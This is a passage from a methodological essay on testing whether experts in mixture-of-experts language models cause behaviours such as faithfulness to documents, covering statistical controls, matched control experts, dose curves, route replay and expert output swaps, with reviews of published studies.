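The team should therefore resample prompts by drawing 50 at random with replacement, keeping all the tokens of each, and recomputing the risk difference. It should repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several prompts reword the same question, it should resample questions instead. For some tests in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) averaged over all facts of the same type before computing intervals, so that many similar questions would not be counted as independent evidence.

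Shuffling the behaviour labels can account for both the number of experts and the correlations between them. The team shuffles the labels at random within each question and records the largest risk difference, in either direction, among all 4,608 experts. It repeats this a thousand times and accepts only experts whose difference with the real labels exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Every token uses the same number of experts, so the risk differences within a layer always add up to zero. If one expert runs 20 percentage points more often in faithful answers, others must run less often by a total of 20 points. Those decreases are real, so no statistical correction will remove them, but they don't show that the other experts have anything to do with memory.

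### Intervening with fair controls

Experts that pass these tests predict the behaviour. To show that the experts also control it, the team has to switch them off or on and count faithful answers again. What the new count shows depends largely on what the team compares it with.

Random experts are a weak comparison if they seldom run. An expert that runs on 1% of tokens in faithful answers cannot have a risk difference above one point, so ranking by risk difference favours experts that run often. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that blocking one expert linked to words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%, while blocking a random expert changed it by 0.0%. But a random expert among 1,024 hardly ever runs, so blocking it usually does nothing. The comparison would have given the same result even if the chosen expert had no special connection with time and simply ran often.

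For each chosen expert, the team should instead draw a matched expert from the same layer that runs about as often on the test prompts but has a risk difference near zero. The team should draw several such sets, because their effects vary. With 19 matched sets, the probability that the chosen experts have the largest effect by chance is 1 in 20.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran controls of this kind on Qwen3-30B-A3B, though for topics and formats rather than behaviours. They forced the model to use the experts that words about religion most often share, one in each of 16 middle layers. This made such words 3.7 times as probable as they were with experts matched for frequency, and 6.6 times as probable as with experts matched for output size. On a held-out list of religious words, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5. Neither frequency nor output size explains the effect,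 but the ratio varies with the control and the word list.

Control experts matched to the chosen ones on frequency may still matter far more to the model. A few "super experts" run rarely but produce extremely large outputs that the rest of the model relies on. Aleksandrov and colleagues identified three in the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, none of which received much more than an even share of tokens. With those three removed, the unadapted model produced no readable answers. Removing a control set that happened to include one could therefore do enormous damage and make the chosen experts look harmless by comparison. Reporting the results of many control sets separately would expose such a case.

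#### Dose curves

The team should also vary the strength of the intervention. Athmaram and colleagues increased the weight of the religion experts step by step, and the probability of religious words rose from 0.0025 to 0.014, compared with 0.0029 in the unmodified model. Random experts given the same weights never raised it above the unmodified level. If the probability rises steadily with the chosen experts and stays flat with random ones, that is good evidence that it matters which experts are chosen.

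The curve also shows whether the effect occurs at ordinary strengths. At a weight of 0.125, an even share among eight experts, the religion experts had no effect. At 0.42, about what the router normally assigns to its top-ranked expert, the probability was 3.45 times the unmodified level. (Rescaling raised these weights to 0.27 and 0.55.) The team's standard setting gave the experts a weight of about 0.96. If faithfulness improved only at weights that high, the experts might not improve it when the model runs normally.

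#### Other tasks

An intervention that makes answers more faithful should leave other abilities intact. The team should test it on questions without a document and on prompts with spurious text, two tests that Fayyaz and colleagues did not report.

Measuring several behaviours can also reveal that a label is wrong. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted the experts they had linked to nature, words about nature became less likely and words about religion more likely. If they had measured only religious words, they might have mistaken these experts for religion experts.

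Similarly, a gain on one task from retraining the router does not show that routing has a special connection with that task. Aleksandrov and colleagues retrained only the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B to assign labels to online comments. The model's F1 score rose from 0.46 to 0.80, although the task involves no conflict between a document and what the model has memorised. This adds to the doubt about whether the gains from Router Lens are specific to using documents.

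#### Separate data

Finally, the team needs three separate sets of questions for choosing experts, for choosing how many to alter and how strongly, and for the final measurement. Suppose it tries ten settings on 300 questions, and none has any real effect. If about half the answers are faithful, each score has a standard error of 2.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best setting would appear about 4 points better than average. This apparent gain will be smaller in practice because all the settings share the same questions, but many reported gains are no larger.

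The three sets should differ in subject matter as well as in their individual questions. If they all contain questions about who developed which product, the team may find experts that specialise in companies rather than in the behaviour.

### Separating the router from the expert

Switching an expert off changes both which experts run and what the layer outputs. Two kinds of exchange between a pair of runs on the same question can separate these effects. In one run the model follows the document, and in the other it answers from memory.

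In the first exchange, the team records which experts run on each question token in the faithful run, along with their routing weights, and imposes the same experts and weights on the run that would otherwise produce the remembered answer. The rest of that run is computed as usual. The second exchange keeps the routes fixed and swaps the experts' outputs. The table gives made-up results for two extreme cases.

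| Routes from | Expert outputs from | Faithful answers if routes matter | Faithful answers if outputs matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory run | Memory run | 20% | 20% |
| Faithful run | Memory run | 80% | 20% |
| Memory run | Faithful run | 20% | 80% |
| Faithful run | Faithful run | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, "outputs from the memory run" means that the newly chosen experts process that run's hidden states. Most real results would probably fall between the two columns.

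#### Replaying routes

Aleksandrov and colleagues replayed routes between the original Qwen3-30B-A3B and versions adapted to label comments. The adaptation added learned vectors, either at the input (prompt tuning) or in the attention steps (prefix tuning), without changing the model's parameters. It replaced more than a fifth of the experts used for the comments' tokens and raised the F1 score by 0.37 with prompt tuning and 0.35 with prefix tuning. Imposing the adapted routes on the original model recovered none of the gain from prompt tuning and about a tenth of the gain from prefix tuning. Most of that tenth came from the weights given to the chosen experts. The choice of experts alone did no better than replacing the same number of experts at random.

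So routing changed a lot while the model's performance improved, but this change accounted for little of the improvement. The experiment covered only the comment's tokens. Routing could have mattered more in the rest of the prompt or in the answer.

A failed replay is only informative if the method can detect an effect when there is one. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*. They scrambled the routers of OLMoE models, then replayed the routes from before the scrambling. Replay raised accuracy on a set of exam questions by 13 to 15 percentage points when they had scrambled four layers, and by 27 to 33 when they had scrambled all 16. All eight comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. None did when they had scrambled only one layer, so replay may miss a small effect.

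They then applied the method to merged models, which combine the parameters of several specialised ones. Merging changed the chosen experts for 27% to 54% of token–layer combinations, but restoring a specialised model's routes did not reliably improve results. One reason may be that different sets of experts can produce similar outputs. The layer's output under the old and new routes had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, even though the experts that were added and those that were dropped produced almost perpendicular vectors. Random routes with the same overlap and weights gave less similar outputs. A team that finds a large risk difference should therefore also check whether the layer's output changes.

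#### Exchanging expert outputs

Lu and colleagues exchanged the outputs of single experts to study how models recall facts, the process that competes with a document for control of the answer. They gave a model prompts such as "The capital of France is" and disrupted the answer by adding noise to the vectors for the subject, here "France". They then restored one expert's contribution from the undisturbed run. In the notation of the first section, an expert's contribution is $c_e = \tilde{p}_e \, \text{Expert}_e(h)$, or zero if it does not run, and the exchange is

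$$\text{Output}' = \text{Output}_{\text{noisy}} + c_e^{\text{clean}} - c_e^{\text{noisy}}$$

They chose the layer and the expert on 128 facts and tested them on another 128. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring expert 69 in layer 44 recovered about half as much of the preference for the true answer as restoring the whole layer's output. Restoring other experts that ran on the same prompt recovered far less. Scaling all contributions to the same length removed more than half of expert 69's advantage, so its effect came partly from the size of its output. Restoring its contribution from a different fact had no effect, which rules out a general boost to the model's confidence.

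In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the others in its layer, but the pair of experts the router picked did better than random pairs. Even a successful exchange can therefore be evidence for a set of experts rather than for a single one. In Qwen, restoring expert 69 never made the true answer the most likely next token, so calling it "the expert that recalls facts" would overstate the result.

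The same exchange would also work for faithfulness, with the faithful run replacing the clean one and the memory run replacing the noisy one. The team should restrict it to experts that run in both and keep the memory run's weights, because otherwise the exchange would also carry over the router's choice. The team should test every expert that runs, including those with no risk difference, because in Marbut and colleagues' study, routing statistics often missed the experts with the most effective refusal signals. The closest published use of this method for a behaviour is by Hassani and colleagues, who made swaps between prompts with and without a user's opinion.

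#### Changes in later layers

Replacing an expert in one layer can still change the routing in later layers. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* tested how much this matters by replacing experts in two recent models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, then repeating the replacement with all later choices of experts held fixed. On 24 multiple-choice questions, holding them fixed left the average size of the effect at 91% of its original value in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4. Later rerouting therefore contributed little to the average effect on these one-token answers, though it could matter more over a long answer, where each token affects the next.

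Holding routes fixed can strengthen an intervention. When Zhang and colleagues applied four existing methods of steering hidden states to Mixtral, the average success rate was 9.5%. It rose to 51.8% when they made the model keep its original routes, so the changes in routing seem to have weakened the steering.

If replaying routes changes whether answers are faithful, the choice of experts matters, although some of the chosen experts may still be interchangeable. If exchanging one expert's output changes whether answers are faithful, but exchanging the outputs of matched experts does not, that expert's own computation contributes to faithfulness and the router is not merely responding to the behaviour.

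### Checking how far the result holds

An expert that passes every test on English questions about companies may still specialise in a kind of English sentence rather than a behaviour. The team should repeat the tests on the same experts with new wordings, new topics and other languages.

Switching languages is a good test because it changes nearly all the tokens at once. Athmaram and colleagues used Chinese words to find religion experts, then measured the effect of those experts on English words. The experts raised the probability of English religious words to about seven times the level produced by random experts, and their effect was larger than that of any of 30 random selections. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the experts cannot simply have been repeating the words used to find them. The equivalent test for faithfulness is to choose experts using English documents and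 test them on Hindi ones.

A test should measure complete answers that the model writes itself, because a shift in the next token's probabilities may not change the model's behaviour, and results from prewritten answers can't settle whether it does. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts linked to money, words about money became 3.6 times as probable as when they promoted random experts. But such words still made up only about 1% of the text the model wrote, no more than with random experts. By contrast, promoting the experts that process the colon in clock times made the model write digits where it would have written program code. Steering only the first four tokens produced most of this effect. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that a digit makes further digits more likely, while a word about money does little to keep the subject going.

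Running the same tests on checkpoints from before and after post-training would show whether the expert's link to the behaviour existed before the model learned the behaviour. If the link appears only after post-training, the team can feed one checkpoint's hidden states into the other's router to test whether the router or its input changed.

Wang, Gu and colleagues ran this test on merged models. Of the expert choices that differed from the specialised model's, 78% to 97% changed when the researchers replaced only the hidden states but not when they replaced only the router. At most 1.8% showed the reverse. Fine-tuning seems to reassign experts little overall, so we might expect a similar result there, but nobody has reported the test for refusal or faithfulness.

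### Which tests the main studies ran

Few studies of behaviours have tested whether routing improves on predictions made from topic and wording alone. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng came closest by comparing how well router scores and word counts predict the function of a reasoning step. The most careful statistical controls come from Lu and colleagues and from Athmaram and colleagues, but they studied facts, topics and formats rather than behaviours. We know of no study that has replayed routes between an answer that follows a document and one that ignores it.

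The table covers the remaining tests.

| Study | Topic and wording | Controls for the intervention | Router separated from expert | Range of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues, faithfulness | Same questions, but a document on one side only | One reading test, no random experts | No | Six models, five test sets |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, refusal | Same requests, 12 stock refusals | Random experts, not matched for frequency | No | Six models, two further languages in one |
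| Bai and colleagues, faithfulness | Documents in every prompt, no baseline for the counts | Experts that the original router favoured | Partly: retrained the router alone | Four models |
| Zhang and colleagues, refusal | Varied response and topic, no paraphrase baseline | General knowledge | Partly: changed hidden states with routes largely fixed | Six models |
| Marbut and colleagues, refusal | Unmatched harmful and harmless prompts | Random experts | Partly: measured outputs whether or not the router picked the expert | Three models, three system-prompt conditions |
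| Hassani and colleagues, sycophancy | Same items with and without an opinion | Mathematics and general knowledge | Partly: swapped the outputs of components | Three models |
| Kompella and Mahajan, refusal | Matched requests | Random directions, harmless requests | Partly: scaled the outputs of experts | Six languages, mostly one model |
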